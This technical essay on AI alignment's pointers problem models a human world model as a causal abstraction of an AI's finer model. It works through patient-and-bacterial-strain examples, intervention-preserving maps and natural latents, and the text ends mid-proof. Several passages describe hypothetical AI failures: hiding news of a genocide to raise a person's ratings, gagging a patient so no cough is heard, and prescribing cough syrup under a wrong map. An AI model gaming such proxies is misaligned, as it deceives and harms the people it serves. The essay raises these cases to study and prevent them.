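# Modeling a human's world model as a causal abstraction of an AI's finer model

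## Why values stated in one model need a map to another

People value things such as health, trees and other people's happiness. These are variables in a person's model of the world (the human model), and an AI system may predict the same world with different, more detailed variables (the AI model). One proposal in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, is to treat the human model as a causal abstraction of the AI model. This means that the human model is coarser, but both models predict the same effects when someone intervenes in the world. Each thing the person values then becomes a function of the AI model's variables.

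The two models can differ a great deal while describing the same facts. A patient thinks of illness as one thing. A system trained on laboratory data might track individual strains of bacteria, have no variable for illness, and still predict the course of the disease far better than the patient can. The system can act on the patient's wish to be well only if something connects "well" to the strains.

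### Latent variables, causal models and interventions

A latent variable is a quantity that a model infers rather than observes directly. Someone who hears a cough through a wall observes the cough and infers the sickness. Most of what people talk about is latent, including ordinary objects such as trees, which the brain infers from the light that reaches the eyes.

Researchers often describe how such variables affect one another with a structural causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from its causes and from outside factors. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) introduces the idea with a disease and one of its symptoms. The symptom's equation is y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease, y is the severity of the symptom, β is the strength of the disease's effect on the symptom, and u stands for everything else that could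 affect the symptom. The equation assigns a value to y and works in only one direction. Suppressing the symptom would not make the disease less severe, even though the equation can be rearranged as x = (y − u)/β. The disease's own equation is x = v, where v covers background factors such as genes and living conditions. Leaving y out of this equation encodes the claim that the symptom doesn't cause the disease.

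An intervention sets a variable by force, so that its usual causes no longer act on it. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill. The gas is connected, the knob is on high, someone has pressed the igniter and there is meat on the grill, so the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If someone forces the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas level stays high, because the change travels only from causes to effects. A person who merely saw a low flame on a working grill would instead conclude that the gas was low.

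Observing that a variable has a certain value can therefore support different predictions than setting it to that value, and data on how often things occur together cannot determine how large the difference is. In Pearl's example, we cannot learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptoms would cure the disease. That requires causal assumptions or experiments. This matters for any system that acts on the world, because its actions are interventions.

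A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better outcomes. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. In a causal model, we can compute that probability by treating the act as an intervention and working out its effects.

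### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) combined these pieces into a simplified model of a person, an agent that has a causal model of the world, updates it on observations, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. Leaving out real people's bias, inconsistency and weakness of will is useful because it shows that a serious difficulty remains without them.

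The difficulty comes from two facts about values taken together. First, the inputs to a person's utility function are mostly latent variables in the human model. People care about trees, cars and other people, not the raw signals reaching their eyes. They don't directly care about molecules either, since people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. Second, people care about the true state of these variables, not their own estimate of it. A person wants a friend to be happy, not just to look happy. Someone may hope that a relative who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, and may never find out.

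A person can even value things that never cross their mind. Wentworth explains this by supposing that the agent evaluates its model lazily, computing a variable only when a decision requires it. To choose between two actions, the agent only needs to know how utility changes with the variables those actions affect. The happiness of a stranger on another continent can therefore be an input to the utility function even if the agent never computes it.

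"Happy" and "tree" are defined within the human model. To speak of their true values, as opposed to the person's estimates, one has to say what they refer to outside that model, and some variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, may refer to nothing. The pointers problem is to say what a person's latent variables correspond to, in the world or in another model, and to define "correspond" precisely enough to give an AI system an objective. The name comes from how things seem to the person. A tree seems to be out in the world, not a variable in a model, and the variable seems to point at it.

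In 2020 Wentworth called this problem "the primary conceptual barrier to alignment right now". *The Open Problems of the AI Alignment Field and Their Cruxes* (2026) still cites it under value learning.

Several shortcuts for learning a person's values fail. In one, an AI system shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Suppose a genocide is under way in a remote country in one of these worlds. The person ranks that world low if the pictures include news reports of mass graves, but about as high as a peaceful world if few of the pictures reveal the genocide. A system that learns from these rankings may conclude that the person wants mass killings kept out of the news. It would then have learned to raise the person's estimate of how things are going, and the easiest way to do that is often to hide bad news.

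The system can't rely on a person to rank descriptions of its possible actions instead, because people can't trace most of the consequences of those actions and would get many of them wrong if they tried. Some actions may not fit into the human model at all. Wentworth's example is genetic engineering, which might have had no place in a premodern thinker's world model. Ranking actions would work for a person with unlimited computing power and an accurate model that had a place for every action.

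Watching what people do does not solve the problem either. Behavior depends on the agent's estimates, so it cannot reveal how the agent would value a situation it has misjudged. It also gives no information about how much a person values the happiness of someone their choices will never affect. Both limits apply even to an agent that reasons perfectly.

One could also state the goal over raw observations, which both models share, instead of over latent variables. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, finds this unsatisfactory because a system's builders care about its effects on its surroundings. Any signal the system receives is only a proxy for those effects, and the system may learn to manipulate the signal. In the patient example, the goal would become "no coughing heard", which the system could meet by gagging the patient.

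Neither the human model nor the AI model is good enough alone. If the AI system plans with the human model, everything the person values is defined, but the predictions are poor and the system's better knowledge goes unused. If it plans with the AI model, the predictions are good, but the variables the utility function takes as input may not exist in that model. Improving the AI model doesn't fix this, because the utility function depends on the human model's variables, which designers can't choose. Wentworth compares the situation to an AI "learning" to imitate a text-search program without access to any text.

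De Blanc had described much the same problem nine years earlier, for a single agent that replaces its model with a better one. In his example, an agent that models the world with classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer has an obvious meaning. In the pointers problem, a person has the old model and the values, while an AI system has the new model and does the planning.

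There is some reason to expect many latent variables to have counterparts in another model. The pattern people call a tree recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree yields information about others. Wentworth points out that an alien with a radically different model could gain predictive power by picking up on the same pattern. But this doesn't provide a method for finding which function of the alien's variables represents a tree.

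*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) presents a more recent formalism with a similar structure. A person's ontology is a function that takes a whole course of events and returns the extent to which each of a finite list of features is present. The value of the course of events is the sum of the features, each weighted by how much the person likes or dislikes it. The features are idealized, in that the person may not be able to compute them. This keeps the value of an outcome separate from the person's judgment of it, as Wentworth wants, but it takes the function from events to features as given. The pointers problem is the question of where that function comes from when the events are states of somebody else's model.

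### The patient and the two strains

Suppose the human model has two variables, Sick and Cough, and Sick causes Cough. The person observes Cough, infers Sick, and assigns utility −1 to being sick and 0 to being well.

The AI model has variables for two bacterial strains instead of a variable called Sick, and either strain can make the patient cough. Strain 1 is present with probability 0.2 and strain 2, independently, with probability 0.1. A map connects the models by setting Sick to 1 if at least one strain is present and to 0 otherwise. It reduces the AI model's four possible states of infection to two.

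| Strain 1 | Strain 2 | Probability | Sick, according to the map | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| present | absent | 0.18 | 1 | −1 |
| absent | present | 0.08 | 1 | −1 |
| present | present | 0.02 | 1 | −1 |

The last three rows give Sick a total probability of 0.28, so the person's expected utility is −0.28. Now suppose the AI system can give a drug that removes strain 1. In the AI model this is an intervention that sets strain 1 to absent. Strain 2 is independent of strain 1, so it is still present with probability 0.1, and expected utility rises to −0.10. A drug that removed strain 2 would raise it only to −0.20. If the system can give just one drug and the two cost the same, it should prefer the first.

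This comparison requires both models. The human model has no variable on which the two drugs differ, and the AI model gives the probability of each strain under each drug but has nothing that marks a strain as bad. A cough suppressant is a useful check because it sets Cough to 0 without changing either strain. Expected utility stays at −0.28, which is right for someone who wants to be well, not just to stop coughing.

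### Using a map, and choosing one

If τ maps states of the AI model to states of the human model, and U is the person's utility function on the human model, then the value of a state s of the AI model is U(τ(s)).

De Blanc used the same composition for his agent with an outdated model, and he also tried to compute the map. His test case is an agent that believes its corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. De Blanc looked for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that would let either model simulate the other as closely as possible. Translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of a move there and translating the result back should give nearly the same result as predicting the effect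 directly. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

A simple search found several local optima. In the best of ten runs, the map sent each end of the long corridor to the matching end of the short one and split the middle location almost evenly (0.503 to 0.496) between the two inner locations of the old model. Applying the old utility function after this map gives the right-hand end of the new corridor utility 1 and every other location 0, as most people would expect. This case is easy because both corridors have ends and the ends look the same to the agent. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is computationally intractable for large models. It also requires both models to have the same possible actions and observations.

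The human utility function can also be composed with a bad map. If the map sets Sick to 1 only when strain 1 is present, the person's expected utility appears to be −0.20, and the drug against strain 1 appears to raise it to 0, although one patient in ten is still ill. The drug against strain 2 appears to be worthless. If the map instead sets Sick to 1 whenever the patient coughs, the cough suppressant appears to be a perfect cure. Both maps are well-defined functions from the AI model to the human model, and a system that used either one would be maximizing the person's utility function, as translated. The human utility function can't rule out either map, because its only input is the map's output.

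There are three main answers to what makes a map the right one. The first is that the two models must agree under intervention, meaning that changing something in the AI model and then translating should give the same result as translating first and then making the matching change in the human model. The second relies on the variables themselves, on the grounds that any adequate model of the world will share some of them. *Natural Latents* (2025) takes this approach for two agents who make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different latent variables, and derives the condition under which one agent can guarantee that its latent variable is a function of the other's. The third is that the right map is the one the person would accept, by their own standards for revising beliefs, as an improvement on their current understanding. On this view, a map chosen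 on any other grounds may not be what they should want.

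## First view: the two models must agree under intervention

A person's values guide their actions, and actions are interventions. The map between the two models therefore has to preserve the effects of actions, and it isn't enough for the models to agree about which things usually occur together.

Xia and Bareinboim (2024) show in *Neural Causal Abstractions* that a coarse model can fit all the observational data and still be badly wrong about interventions. In their example, a cancer drug comes in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and taking both helps only wealthy patients, who have better nutrition and medical care. Researchers simplify the model by dropping wealth and merging the doses into one variable, Treatment, which is 1 if the patient took both. They can set the simplified model's parameters to match the detailed model on every observational quantity. In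 both models, about 85% of the patients who took both doses recover. But if doctors give both doses to everyone, the simplified model still predicts 85% recovery, while the detailed model predicts 50%.

The human model's predictions help someone check whether τ is the right map, even though an AI system that already has τ can score its own forecasts without them. Much of what a person means by "sick" is causal. Sickness brings on coughs, and antibiotics remove it while cough syrup doesn't. If changing the thing that τ translates as Sick does not have the effects that changing Sick has in the human model, τ is probably translating something other than sickness.

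Agreement also lets a person check a plan in their own terms. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) point out that if a coarse and a detailed model of a gas agree under intervention, we can reason about heating the gas in terms of temperature and pressure, without modeling the molecules. They argue that claims such as "raising temperature increases pressure" are meaningful only if the models agree in this way. Similarly, someone who asks an AI system what a drug would do to their health needs their own model of health to agree under intervention with the AI's more detailed one.

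### Exact transformations

Rubenstein and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Each model comes with a list of allowed interventions, all of them "hard", meaning that they fix variables at constant values. Doing nothing counts as an intervention too. Write P_AI[i] for the probability distribution over the AI model's states after intervention i, and P_H[j] for the distribution over the human model's states after intervention j. The human model is an exact transformation of the AI model if there is an intervention map ω such that, for every allowed i,

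τ(P_AI[i]) = P_H[ω(i)]

On the left, we intervene in the AI model and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and carry it out in the human model. Both sides must give the same distribution over the person's variables.

The map ω must be onto and preserve order. Onto means that every allowed intervention on the human model has at least one counterpart in the AI model. Otherwise the person could reason about actions that nothing in the AI model implements. Preserving order means that if one intervention on the AI model adds settings to another, the same holds for their counterparts in the human model. Suppose a total has two parts, and the first is 1 unless an intervention changes it. Setting the second part to 0 makes the total 1, and setting the first part to 0 as well makes the total 0. These steps are compatible in the AI model, but if ω mapped them to do(total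 = 1) and do(total = 0), the second would conflict with the first in the human model. Without the order condition, ω could also pair doing nothing in one model with an intervention in the other.

Exact transformations can be chained. If a textbook model of disease is an exact transformation of the AI model, and the patient's model is an exact transformation of the textbook model, then the patient's model is also an exact transformation of the AI model.

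The definition explains why trials on total cholesterol and heart disease conflicted. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and tested diets that raised or lowered it. Some trials found that higher total cholesterol increased heart disease, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL and HDL, and the current consensus is that LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. The effect of raising total cholesterol therefore depends on which kind the diet raises, so no model with total cholesterol as the cause is an exact transformation of the model with LDL and HDL.

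### The patient with two strains

In the patient example, whether the two models agree under intervention depends on how the strains affect coughing. Suppose first that the patient coughs with probability 0.8 if at least one strain is present and 0.1 if neither is. In the human model, Sick is 1 with probability 0.28, and the patient coughs with probability 0.8 when sick and 0.1 when well. As before, τ sets Sick to 1 if at least one strain is present and leaves Cough unchanged.

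Suppose instead that strain 1 causes a cough with probability 0.9, strain 2 with probability 0.3, and both strains together with probability 0.9. The table gives the AI model's predictions for both cases.

| Intervention on the AI model | Probability of Sick | Probability of Cough, equal strains | Probability of Cough, unequal strains | Counterpart in the human model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.28 | 0.296 | 0.276 | none |
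| remove both strains | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | do(Sick = 0) |
| set strain 1 present, strain 2 absent | 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | do(Sick = 1) |
| set strain 1 absent, strain 2 present | 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | do(Sick = 1) |
| suppress the cough | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | do(Cough = 0) |
| remove strain 1 only | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | no hard intervention |
| remove strain 2 only | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | no hard intervention |

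With equal strains, the first five rows agree exactly with the human model. do(Sick = 1) has the same effect whichever strain makes the patient sick. With unequal strains, do(Sick = 1) has two counterparts in the AI's model, which lead to coughs 90% and 30% of the time, but the human model allows only one cough rate for sick patients. Fitting that rate to observations gives 0.73, the average among sick patients, but this average is accurate only for the observed mix of strains. If a drug removes strain 1, everyone who is still sick has strain 2 and coughs 30% of the time.

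Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for linear models. When several causes act on several effects, a model containing only the average cause and the average effect is an exact transformation of the original if every cause has the same total influence on the effects.

That condition is demanding, though sometimes a different choice of outcome can satisfy it. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) gives an example with two causes and two effects. Each unit of the first cause adds 3 units to the first effect, while each unit of the second cause adds 1 unit to both effects. The plain sum of the effects therefore rises by 3 units for the first cause and 2 for the second. If the coarse model counts the second effect double, each cause adds 3 units to the total and the match is exact, at least for the normal distributions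 in the example. A statistician can choose an outcome variable to get this match, but someone translating a person's values can't, because the person's own variables are the ones to be translated.

Requiring agreement under intervention also helps expose the two bad maps for the patient. One sets Sick to 1 whenever the patient coughs. Suppressing the cough then changes Sick under the map, but in the human model the probability of Sick stays at 0.28, so the map fails whatever the exact probabilities are. The other map, which sets Sick to 1 only if strain 1 is present, is harder to detect. If it were right, removing strain 1 would lower the cough rate to 0.10, but the rate falls only to 0.17 because some patients have strain 2. A person with only a rough idea of how often healthy people cough might not notice the difference. Introducing strain 2 alone is a better test, because the cough rate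 rises to 0.80 while the map still sets Sick to 0.

### Deriving the intervention map

Exact transformations include cases that nobody would call abstraction. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) starts with an extreme one, which works for any two models, however unrelated, such as one of the weather in Peru and one of a patient's health. Each model allows only the null intervention and gives a single state probability 1. If τ maps every state of the weather model to the health model's probability-1 state, the health model is an exact transformation of the weather model. A similar map in the other direction makes the weather model an exact transformation of the health model.

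A human model can also match the AI model's probabilities while missing a causal arrow. Suppose exactly half of a population would survive without a treatment, and the treatment kills that half and saves the other half. The survival rate is 50% with or without the treatment. A human model with the same two variables but no arrow from treatment to survival also gives 50% in both cases, so it is an exact transformation of the AI model even though it omits the AI model's only arrow.

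Beckers and Halpern's remedy is to require the match for every distribution over the outside factors. They show that this amounts to a match in each individual case. Write M_AI(u, i) for the state that the AI model reaches when the outside factors have values u and someone performs i. The human model is a uniform transformation if there is a second map τ_U, from the AI model's outside factors to the human model's, such that

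τ(M_AI(u, i)) = M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))

for every u and every allowed i. The treatment example now fails. For a patient who would have lived, the AI model predicts death under treatment and life without it, and the human model can't produce both.

An arrow can still disappear if we are free to choose ω. Beckers and Halpern give an example with two variables, which we can call Medicine and Recovery. In the AI model Recovery = Medicine, while in the human model the two are unconnected. The allowed interventions on the AI model set Medicine to 0 or 1, and those on the human model set both variables at once to the same value. Suppose τ leaves every value unchanged and ω pairs do(Medicine = 1) with do(Medicine = 1, Recovery = 1), and likewise for 0. The models then agree. The human model can omit the arrow from Medicine to Recovery because its interventions set Recovery directly. The same construction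 works in the other direction, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other.

Another counterexample gives the human model too much detail. We can build this human model from any AI model by adding a switch. Everything works as in the AI model when the switch is on and behaves arbitrarily when it is off. If τ always sets the switch to on, the human model passes no matter what it predicts with the switch off.

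Beckers and Halpern deal with both problems in their definition of τ-abstraction. First, τ has to be onto, so that every state of the human model is the translation of some AI state. This excludes the switch. Second, τ determines ω. Write Rst(x) for all the states that remain possible once an intervention has fixed some variables at x. The derived map ω_τ pairs an intervention X = x on the AI model with an intervention Y = y on the human model exactly when

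τ(Rst(x)) = Rst(y)

In the patient example, removing both strains leaves open the states in which both are absent and Cough has any value. These translate to the states with Sick = 0 and any value of Cough, which are exactly the states that do(Sick = 0) leaves open, so ω_τ pairs the two interventions. In the medicine example, τ changes nothing, so ω_τ can pair do(Medicine = 1) only with do(Medicine = 1) in the other model, and the models visibly disagree about recovery. The rest of the definition is the equation for uniform transformations, with ω_τ in place of ω. The definition also requires that τ_U is onto and that the allowed human interventions are exactly the counterparts of the allowed AI interventions.

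### Strong and constructive abstraction

A τ-abstraction still depends on which interventions are allowed, so a modeler can make a poor map look good by allowing only a few. Strong τ-abstraction removes this choice by requiring every hard intervention on the human model to have a counterpart on the AI model. The two models must also agree under every intervention on the AI model that ω_τ maps to an intervention on the human model.

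Constructive abstraction adds a rule about the form of τ. Divide the AI model's variables into non-overlapping clusters Z₁, …, Zₙ, one for each human variable, plus a leftover cluster that τ ignores. Each human variable is then a function of its own cluster alone:

τ(z₁, …, zₙ, leftover) = (τ₁(z₁), …, τₙ(zₙ))

Beckers and Halpern introduce this last step because it captures the usual way of building a coarse model, not in response to a counterexample. They conjecture that all strong abstractions have this form, apart from a few technical exceptions. Xia and Bareinboim split the construction into grouping variables and grouping values. In their nutrition example, the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish form one cluster, and two dishes get the same value of Calories if 4 × carbohydrate + 9 × fat + 4 × protein is the same for both. This grouping is a causal abstraction only if dishes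 with equal calories have the same effect on body weight.

Strong abstraction excludes some sensible coarse models. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, the finer model describes an object by its mass m, velocity v and height h, and the coarse model describes it by its kinetic energy ½mv² and potential energy 9.81mh. Fixing the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, since v and h can still vary, so ω_τ maps "set the mass" to doing nothing. But setting the mass does change the energies, so strong abstraction fails. The energies are a proper τ-abstraction if we only allow interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

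In another example, the coarse model counts the black pixels in the upper half and in the left half of an image. The halves overlap in the upper-left quarter, so the value of one count limits the possible values of the other. An intervention therefore has to set both counts together.

The patient example has the same problem as the energies. Removing strain 1 leaves both values of Sick possible, because strain 2 may or may not be there. So ω_τ pairs a drug against strain 1 with doing nothing. The drug lowers the probability of Sick from 0.28 to 0.10, while doing nothing leaves it at 0.28, so strictly by the definition, even the version with equal strains is not a strong abstraction. The two drugs that cause this problem are the ones the AI system has to compare.

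Which interventions get this treatment is partly an accident. Beckers and Halpern also have a model of 99 voters in three groups of 33, whose coarse version records only each group's total. If one voter is forced to vote yes, that group's total can be anything from 1 to 33, so it is neither fixed nor completely free. ω_τ then gives no counterpart, and the definition ignores the intervention. The averages that Beckers and Halpern count as constructive abstractions have the same problem as the patient example, since fixing one of several numbers still lets their average take any value. It is sensible to read constructive abstraction as testing only interventions on whole clusters. On this reading, the patient example with equal strains passes, and the two drugs have no translation.

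### What removing one strain does to Sick

A drug against strain 1 changes how Sick gets its value without fixing that value. Some patients become well, and those with strain 2 stay sick. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends τ-abstraction to cover changes like this. A soft intervention replaces a variable's equation with another that can't depend on any new causes. A hard intervention is the special case where the new equation is a constant.

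Suppose the outside factors u₁ and u₂ record whether the patient has caught each strain. The human model's equation is Sick = (u₁ or u₂). After the drug, it becomes Sick = u₂. The equation for Cough doesn't change, and with equal strains the cough rate is 0.17, as in the AI model.

Massidda and colleagues give an explicit formula for the new equation. It translates the human model's state and outside factors into the AI model, applies the AI model's altered equations, and translates the result back. Their example is a circuit that adds two binary digits, a and b, where the coarse model treats the two-digit output as one number. Fixing the last output digit at 1 is a hard intervention on the circuit, but in the coarse model it changes the sum from a + b to 2ab + 1, which is still a function of a and b. The patient's drug also fixes one part of a cluster and leaves the rest to vary.

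With soft interventions, ω may not be unique, because two replacement equations that differ only in states the model never reaches can both satisfy the original matching rule. Massidda and colleagues restore uniqueness by requiring the equations to match in every state, including those the model never reaches.

To follow individual patients, the human model must also allow for different causes of sickness, even if the person can't name any of them. If its outside factor recorded only "caught something" or "caught nothing", no new equation could give the right answer for each patient, because "caught something" covers both people the drug cures and people it doesn't. We could still say that the probability of Sick has dropped from 0.28 to 0.10. That gets the distribution right, which is enough for expected utility in this example, but it doesn't show which patients the drug helps.

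Soft interventions don't fix the version with unequal strains. In that version, removing strain 1 also lowers the cough rate among people who are still sick, from 0.73 to 0.30. To match this, the human model would need a new equation for Cough as well as for Sick. Massidda and colleagues prove that an intervention can change a human variable's equation only if it acts on that variable's own AI variables, and the drug doesn't act on Cough's. The failure shows that "sick" covers two conditions that behave differently, which a person who cares about coughing would want to know.

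### Which definition suits values

In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) use category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine, to put most of these definitions into one form. They call anything we can ask of a model a query, for example "what happens if someone sets these variables?" Every definition then requires that, for matched queries, applying the AI model's query and then τ gives the same result as applying τ and then the human model's query. The definitions differ in which queries must match and how they are paired.

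Some definitions, including exact transformations, pair queries upward. They start from specific interventions on the AI model, such as "remove both strains", and assign each one a counterpart in the human model. Others pair queries downward, from the human model to the AI model. For example, they pair "set Sick", with the value left open, with "set both strains". Lorenz and Tull argue that constructive abstraction is fundamentally a downward pairing and show that an upward pairing follows from it.

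Both directions matter for values. The downward pairing guarantees that a change to the person's variables, such as "make me well", corresponds to something in the AI model. But an AI system choosing between drugs starts with its own options and has to translate them upward, and many of those options will affect only part of a cluster.

| Definition | How interventions are paired | What it makes of "remove strain 1 only" | Are counterfactuals preserved? |
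|---|---|---|---|
| Exact transformation | ω is a free choice | must be left off the list | not necessarily |
| τ-abstraction | τ determines ω | must be left off the list | yes, for listed interventions |
| Strong abstraction (Beckers and Halpern) | τ determines ω | pairs it with doing nothing, so the match fails | yes |
| Constructive abstraction (Lorenz and Tull) | whole clusters with single human variables | does not test it | not necessarily |
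| Soft abstraction (Massidda and colleagues) | τ determines ω, including new equations | gives Sick a new equation | yes |

Lorenz and Tull say there is no consensus on which notion suits which purpose. But transferring values is a fairly specific purpose, and it settles some of the choices.

τ doesn't have to be onto for us to score the AI model's states, because U(τ(s)) is well defined even if τ never produces some human states. But requiring τ to be onto makes the test stricter. Buchholz and colleagues prove that if τ is onto and each human variable depends on its own set of AI variables, at most one causal structure on the human variables fits. So once the AI model and τ are fixed, we can't adjust the human model to fit, and comparing it with what the person actually believes is a real check. If τ isn't onto, the human model can make arbitrary claims about states that never come up, as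 with the switch.

People's models contain things that the AI's model may lack, such as the happiness of ghosts. Buchholz and colleagues allow τ to be random, which offers one way to handle these. Their framework can embed a model in a larger one by adding an independent component whose value is drawn from a fixed distribution. The human model could keep the ghosts' happiness as such a component, which no action of the AI system affects. But the causal structure of the added component is then arbitrary, so agreement between the models gives no evidence about it. It seems reasonable to require τ to be onto for the variables that the AI system's actions could affect, and to treat the rest as having no counterpart in the AI's model.

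For this purpose, τ has to determine ω, because a freely chosen ω can hide the kind of mistake that matters, as in the example where "give the medicine" became "give the medicine and make the patient recover". Buchholz and colleagues instead avoid a separate ω by assigning each AI variable to a human variable. Setting a human variable then corresponds to setting every AI variable assigned to it. They argue that Beckers and Halpern's objection about hidden differences does not apply to their framework, since the match has to hold for all such interventions and does not depend on the probabilities. They are right, because the counterexamples needed short lists of interventions or convenient distributions. But their rule, like constructive abstraction, pairs only interventions on whole groups of variables, so we still need soft interventions to model a drug against one strain.

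**Does each human variable need its own cluster?** Separate clusters let us change one valued thing at a time and check whether the effects are the expected ones. They also rule out the map that computes both Sick and Cough from the cough. But the things people value overlap. Someone's health and their ability to climb stairs both depend on their knees, and there may be no way to set one while leaving the other free. We can still compute either variable from the AI model's state, but some interventions have to set both, as with the pixel counts. A τ-abstraction with a suitable list of interventions can accommodate that, whereas requiring separate clusters would mean changing what the person values to simplify the mathematics.

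Requiring every AI variable to belong to some cluster would be worse. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, consider a model in which smoking and air pollution cause tar deposits in the lungs, and tar causes lung cancer and shortness of breath. Suppose we want a coarse model without tar. If tar has to join one of the other variables, putting it with smoking or pollution stops us from intervening on the two separately. Putting it with cancer makes cancer a direct cause of shortness of breath, and putting it with shortness of breath does the reverse. Leaving tar out works better, as long as the coarse model records that cancer and shortness of breath share a hidden cause.

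Schooltink and Zennaro also clarify when losing an arrow is a fault. If τ merges no values, the coarse model has to keep every arrow between clusters. If τ merges values, every arrow in the coarse model still reflects one in the detailed model, but some of the detailed model's arrows may disappear. Suppose a treatment replaces strain 1 with strain 2 and does nothing else. The AI model needs an arrow from the treatment to the strains, but the human model rightly has none from the treatment to Sick, because Sick does not distinguish between the two strains. In the medicine example, by contrast, the person's own variable, Recovery, did change.

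Rubenstein and colleagues leave open whether the two models must also agree on counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in the same case if something had been different. Xia and Bareinboim define agreement separately for observations, interventions and counterfactuals, so we can require only as much agreement as a given purpose needs. Calculating expected utility requires only the effects of interventions, provided that the person's utility depends on what happens and not on what would have happened otherwise.

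Many people's values don't fit that condition. The treatment that kills everyone who would have lived and saves everyone who would have died leaves the survival rate at 50%. Someone who cares only about how many people survive can be indifferent to it, but not someone who thinks that killing a person who would otherwise have lived is worse than failing to save one. A map that preserves only the effects of interventions could hide the difference from the second person. Harm, blame and gratitude also seem to involve counterfactuals. Since the AI system's designers won't know in advance which of a person's values depend on counterfactuals, it is safer to preserve counterfactuals. The drawback is that the match must then hold for individual cases, so the human model's outside factors have to be fine enough to tell those cases apart.

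Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stricter notion, in which each equation of the human model must correspond to a particular set of the AI model's equations. The transfer of values does not seem to need this in general, since two AI models could give the same answers to all the person's questions but differ in their internal equations.

### Several maps can pass the same test

Even the best of these definitions can only be used to test a given map, not to find one. Rubenstein and colleagues say they provide no criterion for choosing among a model's exact transformations, and a small human model can easily have several. Suppose the patient has a neighbor who is exposed to the same two strains with the same probabilities, independently of the patient, and the AI model covers both people. A map that takes Sick and Cough from the neighbor's body agrees with the human model under every intervention,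 but a system that used it would look after the wrong person.

One remedy is to add observations. If τ has to translate Cough as the sound that the patient actually hears, the neighbor no longer fits. De Blanc's method for translating between corridors similarly required the two models to agree on what the agent will see. Another remedy is to use more of the human model. The patient's sickness also affects whether they go to work and how they sleep, and the more of these connections τ has to preserve, the fewer wrong maps will fit. Restricting τ also matters, because a match shows very little if τ can be any function.

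A harder problem arises when the person is wrong about causes. Some people believe that cough syrup cures the illness by suppressing the cough. Their model agrees with the AI's about the effect of syrup if the map determines Sick from the cough, but not if it determines Sick from the strains. Allowing approximate agreement handles small errors in the person's probabilities, but it doesn't help much here because the models disagree about whether the treatment works at all. The more weight we put on agreement, the more we favor a map under which the AI system could satisfy the person's wish to be well by giving them syrup. The person would presumably prefer to learn that syrup doesn't cure them.

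## Second view: some variables are shared by any adequate model

The second view assumes that both models make the same predictions, but not that they agree about causes. A person can predict coughs well and still be wrong about what cures them. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell work out when shared predictions guarantee a translation between the models. If Sick met their conditions, the variables of any AI model that made the same predictions and could explain them would determine whether the patient is sick, however unfamiliar those variables were.

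Such conditions may not exist. Two models can make the same testable predictions with completely different internal structures, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

### Two agents and two observables

The person and the AI system each assign probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be measurements from different places or times. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents give X₁ and X₂ the same joint distribution. The agents may disagree about everything else, including other observables.

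Each agent also has a latent variable, L_H for the person and L_AI for the AI system, which fully explains how the two observables are related. This condition is called mediation. It means that the observables are independent once we know the latent variable:

P(X₁, X₂ | L) = P(X₁ | L) × P(X₂ | L)

For example, rolls of a die with unknown bias are related, because a run of sixes makes another six more likely. But they are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them.

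The other condition is redundancy. A latent variable is redundant if we can determine it from each observable alone, so that L = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of its frame, since any patch shows it. A natural latent satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. We can measure the temperature from any reasonably large chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are nearly independent.

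Whether Sick is a natural latent depends on the observables. Suppose two laboratories test separate blood samples from the patient without error. If they report only "infected" or "clean", Sick is a natural latent. If they also name the strains, either report still reveals whether the patient is sick, but Sick no longer mediates between the reports, because two reports on the same sick patient will name the same strains. The natural latent is then the list of strains.

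### Why the AI's latent variable fixes the person's

Suppose L_H is redundant and L_AI mediates. Take any value of L_AI, and let p be the probability, given that value, that L_H equals v. Either observable determines L_H, so "f₁(X₁) = v" and "f₂(X₂) = v" always occur together, and the probability that both occur is p. But X₁ and X₂ are independent given L_AI, so that probability is also p × p. Therefore p = p², so p is 0 or 1. This holds for every v, so L_AI determines L_H.

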